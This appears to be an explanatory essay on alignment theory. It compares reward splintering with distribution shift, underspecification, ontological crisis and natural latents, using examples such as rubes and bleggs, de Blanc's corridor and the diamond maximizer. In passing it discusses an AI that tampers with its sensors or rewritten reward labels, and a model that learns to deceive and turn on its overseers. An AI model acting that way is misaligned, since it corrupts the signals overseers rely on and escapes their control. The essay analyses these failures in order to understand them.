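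In these cases the correct label for an input changes, whereas splintering leaves the old labels unchanged. A refactoring has to agree with the old reward wherever the old model applied, so it can't turn an ordinary rube into a blegg. The reward for rubes splinters because of the red furred cube, which never had a label.

The two problems also show up in different data. In the textbook's example of distribution shift, God decides that from tomorrow all cats are dogs and all dogs are cats. The photographs would look the same as today's, so nobody could detect the change without new labels. In the splintering example, anyone watching the conveyor belt can see ten red furred cubes go past but has no labels for them.

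Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that there is no definite answer to whether P(y|x) has changed for the furred cubes. The training distribution fixes a conditional probability only for inputs that could have occurred in training. For other inputs, we can set it to any value without contradicting that distribution, so the usual measures of concept shift can take arbitrary values when deployment includes inputs that could not have occurred in training.

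Chen and Xia's solution is to pair deployment inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the labels within each pair. They find the pairs using optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other over the shortest total distance, and add a smoothing term to make the answer unique. They tested the method on datasets including ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label.

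However, the result depends on how we measure distance. Suppose half the training objects are rubes and half are bleggs, while deployment has equal numbers of red furred cubes and blue smooth eggs. A human calls the cubes rubes and the eggs bleggs. If every feature counts equally, a red furred cube differs from a rube in one feature (texture) and from a blegg in two (colour and shape). The cubes therefore pair with rubes and the eggs with bleggs, and the measured concept shift is 0, ignoring the smoothing. If texture counts three times as much as each other feature, the cube is at distance 3 from a rube and 2 from a blegg. The cubes then pair with bleggs and the eggs with rubes, so the labels disagree in every pair and the measured shift is 1, the maximum. Someone therefore has to decide how much texture matters before using the method, and the splintered reward doesn't specify that.

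When a model has too few features, a splintered concept can look like concept shift. If a hospital model's only input is whether a patient's heart has stopped, the introduction of heart transplants lowers the probability that such a patient is permanently unresponsive, so P(y|x) changes. If the model also has an input for whether a machine is pumping the patient's blood, P(y|x) stays the same for patients without the machine, and patients with it are a new kind of input.

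### The white cat

In a comment under Armstrong's 2020 post, the computing scientist Koen Holtman objected that the link between splintering and distribution shift is weak. He imagined an image classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures of black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. When it is shown white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas, it is outside its training distribution and will make mistakes, but its features F and probabilities Q have not changed. Holtman saw a shift as something that happens to a system, and splintering through refinement as a change the system makes to itself. He was also willing to say that splintering has two possible causes, landing outside the distribution and updating the model.

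Armstrong's definitions do cover the white cats. A technical companion to the 2020 post, *model splintering formalism*, lists "environment extension" as a type of refinement that only requires E to grow. By that definition, the model changed when the white cats arrived.

But it changed only because someone outside the classifier redefined E. Holtman's classifier gives a probability of "cat" for each of the 2^240,000 pictures possible in its format, so it has no internal boundary between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. E describes where its designers have reason to trust it. If we drop E and leave Q undefined where the model doesn't apply, as Armstrong later did, the white cat isn't even an extension, because this classifier's Q is defined everywhere. Holtman is therefore right about the classifier. Armstrong can reply that the labels have splintered for anyone who can describe both colour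 and species, since "cat" and "black animal" fit the training pictures equally well, but only "cat" fits a white cat.

Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. To guard against a shift, we might improve the agent's surroundings or have the agent detect when they stop resembling its training environment. To guard against a bad refinement, we might change the learning system so that dangerous kinds of splintering become less likely. Holtman agreed that once things have gone wrong, the responses, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself, without anyone switching it off.

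Holtman's preventive measure was to have the reward function refer only to a few features that every later model is sure to keep, namely sensor readings and commands to the agent's motors or other actuators. He connected this to his discussion of symbol grounding in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). A thermostat built this way is rewarded for the number on its thermometer, and no discovery about the nature of heat could make that number ambiguous. The measure would not help the cat classifier, whose features never changed and which needs pictures of white cats. Another drawback is that the measure rewards the reading rather than what the reading is supposed to measure, so Armstrong's AI with the carbon dioxide detectors could satisfy such a reward by tampering with them.

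### Shift and model change can come separately

If we take Holtman's distinction seriously, there are four combinations to consider.

| | The model stays the same | The model changes |
|---|---|---|
| No distribution shift | The classifier sees more black cats and white dogs. It gets them right, and nothing splinters. | A physicist starts predicting how light bends in water from the sine of its angle. The predictions improve, and nothing splinters. |
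| Distribution shift | The classifier sees white cats. "Cat" and "black animal" now disagree. | Tablets come onto the market, and an advertising system adds them to its model. "Touch screen" and "small screen" now disagree. |

In the top left cell, the classifier already has the wrong rule, but more pictures of the same kind will never reveal it.

The physicist's change of rule can make a large difference to predictions. For a ray that enters water at 60 degrees from the vertical, a rule fitted to small angles, which treats the angle of refraction as proportional to the angle of incidence, predicts 45 degrees under the surface. The sine rule predicts about 40.5 degrees, which matches measurement. The rays are the same under both rules, and a reward for hitting a target with the beam has the same meaning.

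Dive into Deep Learning gives a real example of the bottom left cell. A company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine, which had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture. The detector learned to recognize that texture, so it did well on further images from the engine but failed badly in a real car.

Suppose a system has a rule to show short advertisements on mobile devices, and all the mobile devices it has encountered have small touch screens. Then tablets appear, which have larger touch screens, and the engineers add a new category. The rule could now be read as either including tablets or excluding them.

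It is no accident that both cases of splintering are in the bottom row. Suppose a new model adds features but no new environments, so that everything in E∗ has a counterpart in E. Then the equation R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) fixes the reward everywhere, and two refactorings cannot disagree. This is why the reward of the AI with the customer survey did not splinter when it merely learned to recognise smiles. For rival refactorings to disagree, the new model has to contain some situation that the old one did not cover. (A reward can also splinter because it has no simple successor at all, as may happen in an ontological crisis, and that requires no new situation.)

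For splintering, the new situation only has to be possible under the new model, even if it hasn't occurred. In an example Armstrong gave Filan on AXRP, an AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad". The AI then develops the ability to change the writing. Before it alters any picture, it can foresee an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Its reward has splintered, even though the pictures it receives haven't changed. If it then alters them, it will have caused a distribution shift itself.

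The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related argument against describing AI failures as distribution shifts. He imagined a model that stays in one environment and grows more intelligent during training, until it realises that it could turn on its overseers. He also gave the example of humans, who developed in their ancestral environment the skills that make them dangerous to other animals, and only then used those skills to change their surroundings. The shift was therefore a result of the underlying problem. The person he was answering replied that both cases still involve harmful behaviour in situations absent from training, which is a shift. Ngo responded that any catastrophe then counts as a distribution shift by definition, because training contained no catastrophes. He compared this to explaining dangerous human behaviour by saying that people now live in different places.

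Whether splintering describes Ngo's case better than distribution shift depends on what goal the model learned. It may have learned to do what its overseers approve of while it had no way of fooling them. Approval and good behaviour went together then, but they separate in its world model once it learns how to deceive. This is splintering without a change in the model's surroundings, which the term "distribution shift" doesn't cover. Alternatively, the model may have had a clear, harmful goal all along and only lacked the means to achieve it. In that case, splintering doesn't explain why it became more dangerous, because none of its concepts broke down. Similarly, a burglar who learns to pick locks understands locks better but has the same goal as before.

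### Does AIXI miss anything?

We can use numbers to test Armstrong's claim that nothing in AIXI would mark the move from classical to quantum physics. Suppose the shortest program for a classical world is 100 bits shorter than the shortest one for a quantum world. AIXI favours short programs, so it initially prefers the classical one by 2^100 to 1. Suppose also that each result from a certain kind of experiment is twice as likely on the quantum program. After 90 results, AIXI still prefers the classical program by 1,024 to 1. After 100 the two are level, and after 110 it prefers the quantum program by 1,024 to 1. AIXI doubles the odds in favour of the quantum program after every result, including the one that puts that program ahead.

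Almost the whole reversal takes place within 20 experiments, so a program that monitored the odds could still raise an alarm whenever a new hypothesis became the favourite. But the alarm would also go off when AIXI found out which of two keys opened a door. The odds show that AIXI now favours a different hypothesis, but not whether it has learned a new fact or lost an old concept, and in this form Armstrong's claim still holds.

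AIXI lacks a list of features to watch, but a Bayesian system, one that revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, can have one. For example, a Bayesian model of the factory with variables for colour and texture would lower the probability that a red object is smooth when the furred cubes arrived, and an alarm could watch that probability. Armstrong told Filan on AXRP that he wants extrapolation to look Bayesian in retrospect. In the 2020 post he argued that we can always describe a change of model as Bayesian updating once we know which feature was missing, but that the hard part is working out what to do about the missing feature.

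AIXI also handles this easily because its reward is part of its input. Its goal isn't about atoms, so the goal is unaffected if atoms turn out to be something else. This is an extreme version of the design Holtman recommends. If we gave AIXI a goal about the atoms in the program it currently gives the most weight, someone would have to define what that goal meant when another program took its place.

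Holtman's comment also raises a problem for the table above. He wrote that AIXI and most deep neural networks never change their features, and that all the learning goes into Q. We can describe any system this way if we count every change as a change in Q, so whether a system has changed its features depends partly on how we describe it. Before we could say that a neural network's features had changed, we would have to decide which patterns inside it count as features.

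### Underspecification and its relatives

Jacy Reese Anthis raised a different objection when Armstrong and Gorman published their four definitions in 2022. Machine learning already had several names for data that support more than one answer, and Anthis listed three of them and asked exactly how splintering differed.

*Predicting is not Understanding*, by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, defines underspecification as the existence of several models that are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in some way we care about, such as how they do on unfamiliar data. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that ran into this with a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but samples from healthy men were hard to get, so it asked university students for blood. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by signs of the disease, but it could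 also do so by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption.

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many explanations for the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a killing. The explanations can lead to the same predictions. If everyone in a town with a high income also has large savings, a bank can use either one to explain who repays loans and will lend to the same people.

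Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are about equally good give conflicting predictions for particular cases, and it can happen without distribution shift. For example, if two loan-approval models each classify 90 of 100 applicants correctly but make their mistakes on different people, their predictions conflict for 20 applicants.

In reward splintering, rival refactorings must agree on familiar cases. The two loan models already disagree on such cases, so this form of predictive multiplicity is not reward splintering. The Rashomon effect covers the situation before splintering, when "count red" and "count smooth" both describe the same reward and choosing between them makes no difference yet.

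Underspecification is much closer to splintering. The startup's blood test and Holtman's white cat are plain cases of underspecification, and calling them splintering adds little except to identify when the ambiguity starts to matter. The girl's lessons about dogs were underspecified as soon as they ended, but her reward splintered when the calf became a possibility. Knowing when this happens helps a system decide when to stop and ask. Armstrong's definition also ignores complicated rules, which leaves fewer rival rules to consider but requires saying what "complicated" means.

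An underspecified problem has too many solutions, and more labels would narrow them down. Splintering is more than underspecification when none of the candidate solutions is right. Nobody could supply the labels for Homer's "honour", for example, and a reward with no natural successor has too few solutions.

Anthis also asked whether the difference might be that splintering concerns features within a model rather than the model as a whole, and what it would mean for one to fail without the other. A model can fail while its concepts still apply. For example, if a traffic camera's lens slowly gets dirty, its classifier will make more and more mistakes about blurred cars, although everyone still agrees on what a car is. The dirty lens has caused a distribution shift, but the label "car" has not splintered.

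### Finding the features that come apart

Some of Armstrong's experiments suggest that an AI can detect which features are about to conflict before anyone sees how it behaves. In an example he described on AXRP, each image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. If, for simplicity, each digit has four distinctive curves, there are eight candidate rules.

If the AI also sees unlabelled images in which the top and bottom digits vary separately, the eight rules form two groups, because the four curves within each digit still always agree with one another. If other images also combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the rules form four groups. Unlabelled images provide information only about P′(x), the same information that the reweighting method uses. Here the AI uses it to choose which questions to ask a human. It would reveal nothing about a concept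 shift, which leaves P(x) unchanged.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the smiling pictures into a public benchmark. The labelled images pair a smiling face with the word "happy" and an unsmiling face with "sad", and other images mix the pairings. A system that detects a mismatch between the expression and the word has to produce several candidates for what the labels meant, ideally one based on the expression and one based on the word. Armstrong told Filan that choosing two candidates from everything in the picture that might have mattered is a human judgement.

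That judgement led a reader to ask how the organisers would stop people from cropping each image and training one classifier on the upper part with the face and another on the lower part with the text. They replied that they would ask entrants not to, since cropping would rely on the entrants' own knowledge of the features. Holtman remarked that using such knowledge would be cheating in a test of general ability, but that he would want plenty of it in a safety product he was buying. The organisers said the benchmark was a toy version of a tool to alert engineers who know their field when features splinter in a deployed model. A human can supply the list of features to watch for that purpose, but an AI that has to extend its own goals in unfamiliar circumstances would need to find the features itself.

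Detecting a distribution shift is not enough to detect splintering. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors of unusual inputs on 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained in different ways on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It examines how training affects detection, which is close to underspecification, where networks with the same design and task can differ in how they handle unfamiliar inputs. But even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would flag the first reddish-purple rube, which is harmless because all the natural refactorings agree about it. A detector of splintering should ignore that rube and flag the white cat, so it needs at least two candidate rules to compare.

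## Ontological crisis compared with splintering

When de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent learns quantum physics, its new model no longer contains the atoms that its goal refers to. A detector that compares candidate rules on unfamiliar inputs would not help, because the agent's sensor readings look the same as before. De Blanc proposed a way to translate such goals in 2011. Working through his method shows that an agent can have an ontological crisis without splintering, or splintering without an ontological crisis.

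### Translating a goal

De Blanc calls the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent's goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to every state in O₀. To score the states in O₁, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then evaluate a new state by applying φ and then U, which is written U ∘ φ. The map is stochastic, so it can turn one new state into a set of probabilities over old states. If φ maps a new state to two old states with probability one half each, the new state's utility is the average of theirs.

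Programmers can write U by hand because they designed O₀, but they may not understand an ontology the agent has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore wants a procedure that finds φ from the structure of the two models and ignores the states' labels. His procedure covers ontologies with finitely many hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state.

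Along with φ, the procedure looks for a map in the other direction, from O₀ to O₁. With both maps, an agent can use either model to simulate the other. For example, to predict what a step to the right does in O₁, it can translate its position into O₀, predict the result there and translate it back. De Blanc's criterion adds up the errors in such predictions, for every action and in both directions, and the errors in predicting sensor readings. It measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are correct and infinite if the prediction rules out something that can happen. The procedure searches for the two maps that minimize the total. U isn't part of that total, so φ doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

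An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its goal, like AIXI's, concerns only its percepts, or sensor readings. It may replace its theory of what causes the readings, but the set of possible sequences of readings stays the same, so a utility function on those sequences keeps its meaning. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and the agent may manipulate its readings instead. Holtman's design has the same drawback.

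### Four squares that turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting points, and the best φ it found was this:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
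|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for old square 4 and 0 elsewhere. The bottom row then gives new utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should stand at the new right end, as most people would expect.

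Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second square. The new utilities are then the numbers in the row for old square 2: 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. New square 2 is worth as much as old square 2 was, and new square 3 is worth about half as much. If a trolley blocks new square 2, the agent will stand in new square 3 and treat its goal as about half achieved.

The two goals fare differently because of the sensors. If φ turned the new right end into a middle square, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end when it actually sees the right one. The error would be infinite, so the ends must match. But the three new middle squares look alike, so only the effects of moving can show how they correspond to the two old ones. New square 3 is equally far from both ends, and φ divides it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3.

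An agent that couldn't divide a square would have to choose between two maps. One counts new squares 2 and 3 as old square 2, and the other counts new squares 3 and 4 as old square 3. The maps are mirror images, so they score equally on de Blanc's criterion. φ is almost exactly their average.

Because φ doesn't depend on the goal, it can't reflect why someone wanted the second square. The agent should now go to square 2 if the attraction was a shelf one step from the left end, but to square 3 if it was the view of the right end from two steps away. These were the same place in the old corridor. De Blanc mentions that even his own goal has another reading, in which the agent should perhaps stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. He thinks this stretches plausibility a bit.

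A goal about percepts would not entirely avoid the difficulty. In the old corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times always sees the right end. In the new corridor, it sees neither end after the same moves. An agent with a utility function on sequences of percepts avoids a crisis only because its designer had to assign a value to every sequence in advance, including this one, which the designer thought could never occur.

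### Re-expressing a goal and extending it

U ∘ φ has the same form as Armstrong's refactoring equation, R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)). Both map a new situation back to the old model and then apply the old goal. However, q maps each new environment to exactly one old environment, while φ can map a new state to several old states, each with a probability. q is also defined only on E∗₀, the part of the new model that overlaps the old one, while φ is defined on every state in O₁.

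As the customer survey illustrated, two exact refactorings of R can disagree only outside E∗₀, because inside it both must equal R(q(e∗)). This assumes that q is already fixed, but in the corridor either of the mirror-image maps could serve as q. For an agent that wants the second square, one map makes new square 3 worth 1 and the other makes it worth 0, even though the old model was supposed to cover the whole corridor.

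Re-expressing a goal and extending it are separate problems. Re-expressing a goal means stating it in new terms for situations the old model already covered, which requires a map between the old model and the new one. Extending a goal means deciding what it implies for situations that have no counterpart in the old model. The corridor requires only re-expressing the goal. In the case of the red furred cube, the factory AI still describes objects by colour and texture and can still value an ordinary rube, so its goal only needs extending.

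The distinction also shows how ontological crisis and reward splintering differ by definition. De Blanc's agent has a crisis if its utility function isn't well defined in the new ontology, even if a good translation is easy to find. A reward splinters only if it has no natural refactoring, or several that conflict. The goal of standing at the right end therefore leads to a crisis without splintering, and the furred cube splinters a reward without a crisis. The second square also leads to a crisis, but it counts as splintering only if we let q vary. Armstrong's definition takes q as given, so strictly speaking it isn't splintering, although the goal has two plausible successors. On these definitions, not every crisis is splintering, and splintering is not a form of ontological crisis, although Armstrong has called it one.

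Re-expressing a utility function can go wrong even when the map is obvious, as one of de Blanc's readers pointed out. Suppose an agent believes its world is a line of positions from 0 to 9 and wants to get as far along it as possible. It then discovers that each position is really ten, so the line runs from 0 to 99. The obvious map divides by ten and drops the remainder, so positions 90 and 99 both count as 9, and the agent has no reason to go past 90. With the smoother utility (x − 4.5)/10, it would continue to 99, and the average over positions 90 to 99 would still be 9. But this is not an exact refactoring, because position 90 is now worth 8.55 instead of 9.

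De Blanc's closing remarks suggest merging the two problems. His agent can be uncertain about which model is correct and, within each model, about which state it is in. He suggests that we could instead specify a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. For the corridor, this model would have nine states, four for the short corridor and five for the long one. The programmer would assign utilities to the first four, and the agent would have to work out utilities for the other five. Every change of ontology would then involve extending a partly specified goal.

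If this worked, a general method for extending goals would also resolve ontological crises, as Armstrong hopes. But somebody would have to include the five-square corridor in the model before the agent discovered it. The states that the programmer scored would also never occur, because once the agent learns that the corridor has five squares, it knows that it was never in any of those four states. The factory AI is better off, because its labelled rubes are real objects that it can examine again with better sensors.

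### Diamonds in a universe without atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, posted on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamonds because they have a precise physical definition. The page defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, and the agent's utility as the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Because the goal is precise and computation is almost unlimited, much of the remaining problem is finding the diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

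Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, and have it measure diamond by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments reveal nuclei, AIXI-atomic can't adopt nuclear physics because none of its hypotheses include nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that fits its data is that a computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on AIXI-atomic's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer.

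This is not an ontological crisis by de Blanc's definition, because the agent never changes its ontology and its utility function always has a value. But the agent ignores every diamond we would recognise, so keeping its ontology fixed prevents the crisis without making the agent do what its programmers wanted.

We would prefer the agent to accept nuclear physics and conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc had published one for small, finite models. The agent also cannot just ask its programmers what to do, because if it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields, it has to rebind "programmer" first.

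Nuclear physics also raises questions that the programmers could not have asked, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, once we think of minds as made of parts and find that chimpanzees have only some of them. It suggests separating the formal part of the problem from such edge cases, for instance by asking how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope. This separation is close to the distinction between re-expressing and extending.

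However, carbon-14 also shows that someone has to draw the line between the two. About one carbon atom in a trillion in living things is carbon-14, so the programmers had presumably handled some and called it carbon. If q takes carbon-14 to the old category "carbon", the equation for refactorings requires the agent to count it. If we leave carbon-14 out of E∗₀ because the old model had no way to describe it, the equation does not determine its value. Our choice of where E∗₀ ends therefore partly determines what a carbon-14 diamond is worth.

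A commenter on the page argued that the whole problem is an artifact of the example, because nobody would give a real agent a goal by writing out a model of the world and specifying what a diamond is in it. If the agent learned from experience what a programmer is, the commenter said, it can use the same process to find the programmers under its new physics. This is a good answer to the problem of re-expressing the goal, and Armstrong's factory AI does something similar when it goes back to its training examples and works out that the rubes contained palladium. It doesn't settle the question of carbon-14, because the agent can't learn which isotope mattered from examples that never separated them.

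### Crises in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function refers to them. A prankster then "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one, so the robot crashes.

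In a 2011 list of possible ontological crises, Armstrong rated a crash, where the agent can no longer understand its world, as no danger at all. He worried most about an agent whose new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice. One commenter doubted that an agent with a scrambled goal would be harmless, since some part of it, such as its memory manager, might keep working and end up directing the rest.

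Wei Dai thinks that people face a crisis like the robot's. Our everyday models treat ourselves, other people and dumb matter as basic, and someone's pain appears in them almost as a label attached to that person. Physics has no such labels. People keep their everyday ontology instead of translating their values into physics, which they consult when it helps them predict something. A physicist can therefore comfort a crying child without knowing which movements of particles constitute pain. Wei Dai calls this approach rather clever, but doubts that it will work in a future where people have countless copies or merge into group minds. Avoiding the translation gives people little help in extending their values to such cases.

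One reply was that people's values already refer to the physical world indirectly. One process in the brain turns the world into a mental map and another turns the map into a judgement, so we can combine the two into a function from the world to judgements. This is U ∘ φ again, with perception as φ. The combined function works where perception works, but people looking at a merged mind would disagree about how many persons their mental maps should include.

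LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai, writing on the same forum, considers it a mild crisis at most, because an ontology of gods, people and matter hardly changes if the number of gods turns out to be zero. But a small change in ontology can have a large effect on a goal. A commenter described someone who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, so other considerations only break ties. If this person stops believing, those considerations become the whole goal.

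Another commenter argued that finding out that something isn't real is a much harder problem than finding out that it isn't fundamental. Carbon atoms turned out not to be fundamental, but nuclei with six protons can take their place. If God doesn't exist, nothing can take the place of God's approval. De Blanc's procedure cannot show this difference in its answer. Since φ assigns every new state to old ones, U ∘ φ always gives a number, even for a goal with no real successor. Wei Dai thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some human values have no satisfactory translation.

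### When people's own concepts break

The programmers of AIXI-atomic could recognise a diamond when they saw one, but human preferences are not always that clear. In 2020 Armstrong distinguished "genuine human preferences, not expressed in sufficient detail", such as how to stack the Lego blocks, from preferences that are "fundamentally underdefined", such as Homer's preference for honour. More feedback helps only with the first kind.

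Armstrong thinks that Homer, like most people in an honour culture, would have felt strongly that honour was a single, well-defined thing, perhaps even a concrete object. He asks readers how they would have advised Homer to program an AI to increase honour. He rules out the answer that Homer should have used our concepts, because ours will splinter too.

Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom, a continuous sense of identity and a body made of carbon compounds. We can already say that the carbon is not essential. Armstrong thinks the question of whether someone without continuous experience could be happy has no answer, and that people will have to choose one. Some choices would still be clearly bad, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy.

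Total rest mass, his example from special relativity, shows that physical quantities can become ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two one-kilogram lumps of clay fly towards each other, each at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Their rest masses add up to 2 kilograms, but the rest mass of the two lumps as a single system is 2.5 kilograms. That is also the rest mass of the combined lump if they collide and stick together without losing energy. Suppose Newtonian programmers had told an agent to keep the total constant. The collision violates this goal if the total is the sum of the parts, which rises from 2 to 2.5 kilograms, but not if it is the rest mass of the system, which is 2.5 throughout. The programmers had no reason to distinguish the two totals, which are practically equal at everyday speeds, so no measurement would show which one they meant. On AXRP, Armstrong said that there were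 not really several ways to carry inertial mass over into relativity, which is more plausible for a single lump than for a total.

People have sometimes extended an underdefined concept well. One of Armstrong's favourite examples on AXRP is votes for women, which follow fairly directly from "all men are created equal" even though they contradict what its writers intended. He says people constructed legal equality out of conflicting urges about fairness, and thinks they could have constructed something else. An AI may also be able to act acceptably while a question stays open. For people who haven't worked out how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, the question has no answer, but under most of the answers they might give, the world would still contain both art and people.

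Whether a preference is unexpressed or underdefined doesn't depend on whether the agent has to re-express it or extend it. The corridor agent's designer may have wanted the second square because of the shelf, in which case the preference is unexpressed and the agent only needs to ask. If the designer picked the square for no reason, the preference is underdefined and asking will lead the designer to make a new decision.

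### From repainted cars to new physics

In 2016 Armstrong suggested that ontological crises and misbehaviour outside the training environment might be the same problem. In both, an AI loses regularities it had relied on, either because it learns that they were never quite as it had modelled them or because its environment has changed. He later developed this idea into a continuum that runs from repainted cars to changes of ontology.

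The continuum makes sense as a ranking by difficulty, since the car has one obvious extrapolation and an extreme change of ontology may have none. But the cases also differ in what the agent has to do:

| Case | Re-expressing the goal | Extending the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A car in a new colour | Not needed | Needed, with an obvious answer |
| A red furred cube | Not needed | Needed, with rival answers |
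| The right end of the corridor | Needed, with an obvious answer | Not needed |
| The second square of the corridor | Needed, with rival answers | Not needed |
| Diamonds after nuclear physics | Needed, with an obvious answer for carbon-12 | Arguably needed for carbon-14 |

The furred cube is a harder case than the repainted car, but it is no closer to a change of ontology. The example of the right end of the corridor does involve a change of ontology, but it has an easy answer. Holtman drew a similar conclusion about systems whose features never change. He found it easy to describe their failures as splintered rewards, but harder to see how they could have an ontological crisis.

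For a designer, the difference affects what information the agent needs. An agent can often improve its map between two models by studying the world, without learning more about what people want. But the factory AI can't work out which bin the furred cube belongs in by learning more facts about the cube.

### When a translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who may stand for a human and an AI or for an old and a new scientific theory. Each explains the world using latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable can be re-expressed as a function of Bob's, even if she doesn't know which latent variable he uses.

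The result requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and to agree on how to divide the world into those parts. Each agent's latent must also explain the whole connection between the parts, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to determine it. Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

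Temperature is approximately natural. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks reveals the temperature of both, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about the other. Any theory that predicts the chunks equally well and fully explains how they are connected must therefore contain enough information to work out the temperature, even if it contains no atoms. This helps de Blanc's agent with the heated region. If the old temperature is f(Λ), where Λ is the new theory's latent, the agent can replace U(temperature) with U(f(Λ)), which is U ∘ φ with a map φ that doesn't need to split anything.

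The guarantee holds because redundancy makes Alice's latent part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Bob's latent must contain everything they have in common. Redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, is also necessary, because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent and Alice's must follow from whichever he chooses.

The theorem still holds approximately when both conditions have small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at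 most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

The theorem is less tolerant of disagreement about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers the case where two agents' predictions are only approximately the same, and describes this as a potential weakness. This matters for ontological crises because agents often change their ontology after a prediction fails. In the corridor, the old model predicts that three steps from the left end will bring the right end into view, and the new model predicts that they won't, so the theorem doesn't apply. It can still apply to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly, but it can only help re-express the goal, because those correct predictions don't determine what the goal should mean where the old model doesn't apply.

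Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent once we know that quantity. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether models that predict identically must have translatable concepts. It also mentions another approach, Eisenstat's condensation, which concerns how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

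The redundancy condition lets us measure what happened to honour. Suppose that in Homer's society half the men had a good reputation, and that these were exactly the courageous ones. Either quality was then enough to determine a man's honour. If reputation and courage later match only 80 per cent of the time, knowing whether a man is courageous leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about his reputation, out of a possible 1. Honour in the sense of reputation is no longer close to a natural latent of the two, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a later theory of that society will have anything corresponding to it.

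## Goal misgeneralization compared with splintering

Goal misgeneralization depends on what a system does. To identify it, somebody has to observe the system in a new situation and find that it is still skilful but is using its skills for the wrong thing. We can check for splintering without watching anyone act, for example by asking whether honour still has a clear successor. Researchers have defined goal misgeneralization in several ways that classify some cases differently, and none of these definitions covers the same cases as splintering.

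### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there looks more like an agent's than a device's. An agent, in this sense, picks its actions to reach some goal, while a device follows a fixed rule that links what it senses to what it does, such as "turn left at a wall".

To compare the two explanations, we need a list of possible goals R, a list of possible devices d, and a prior weight η for each. We then calculate how probable the observed path τ is on each explanation:

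p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the goals,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the devices.

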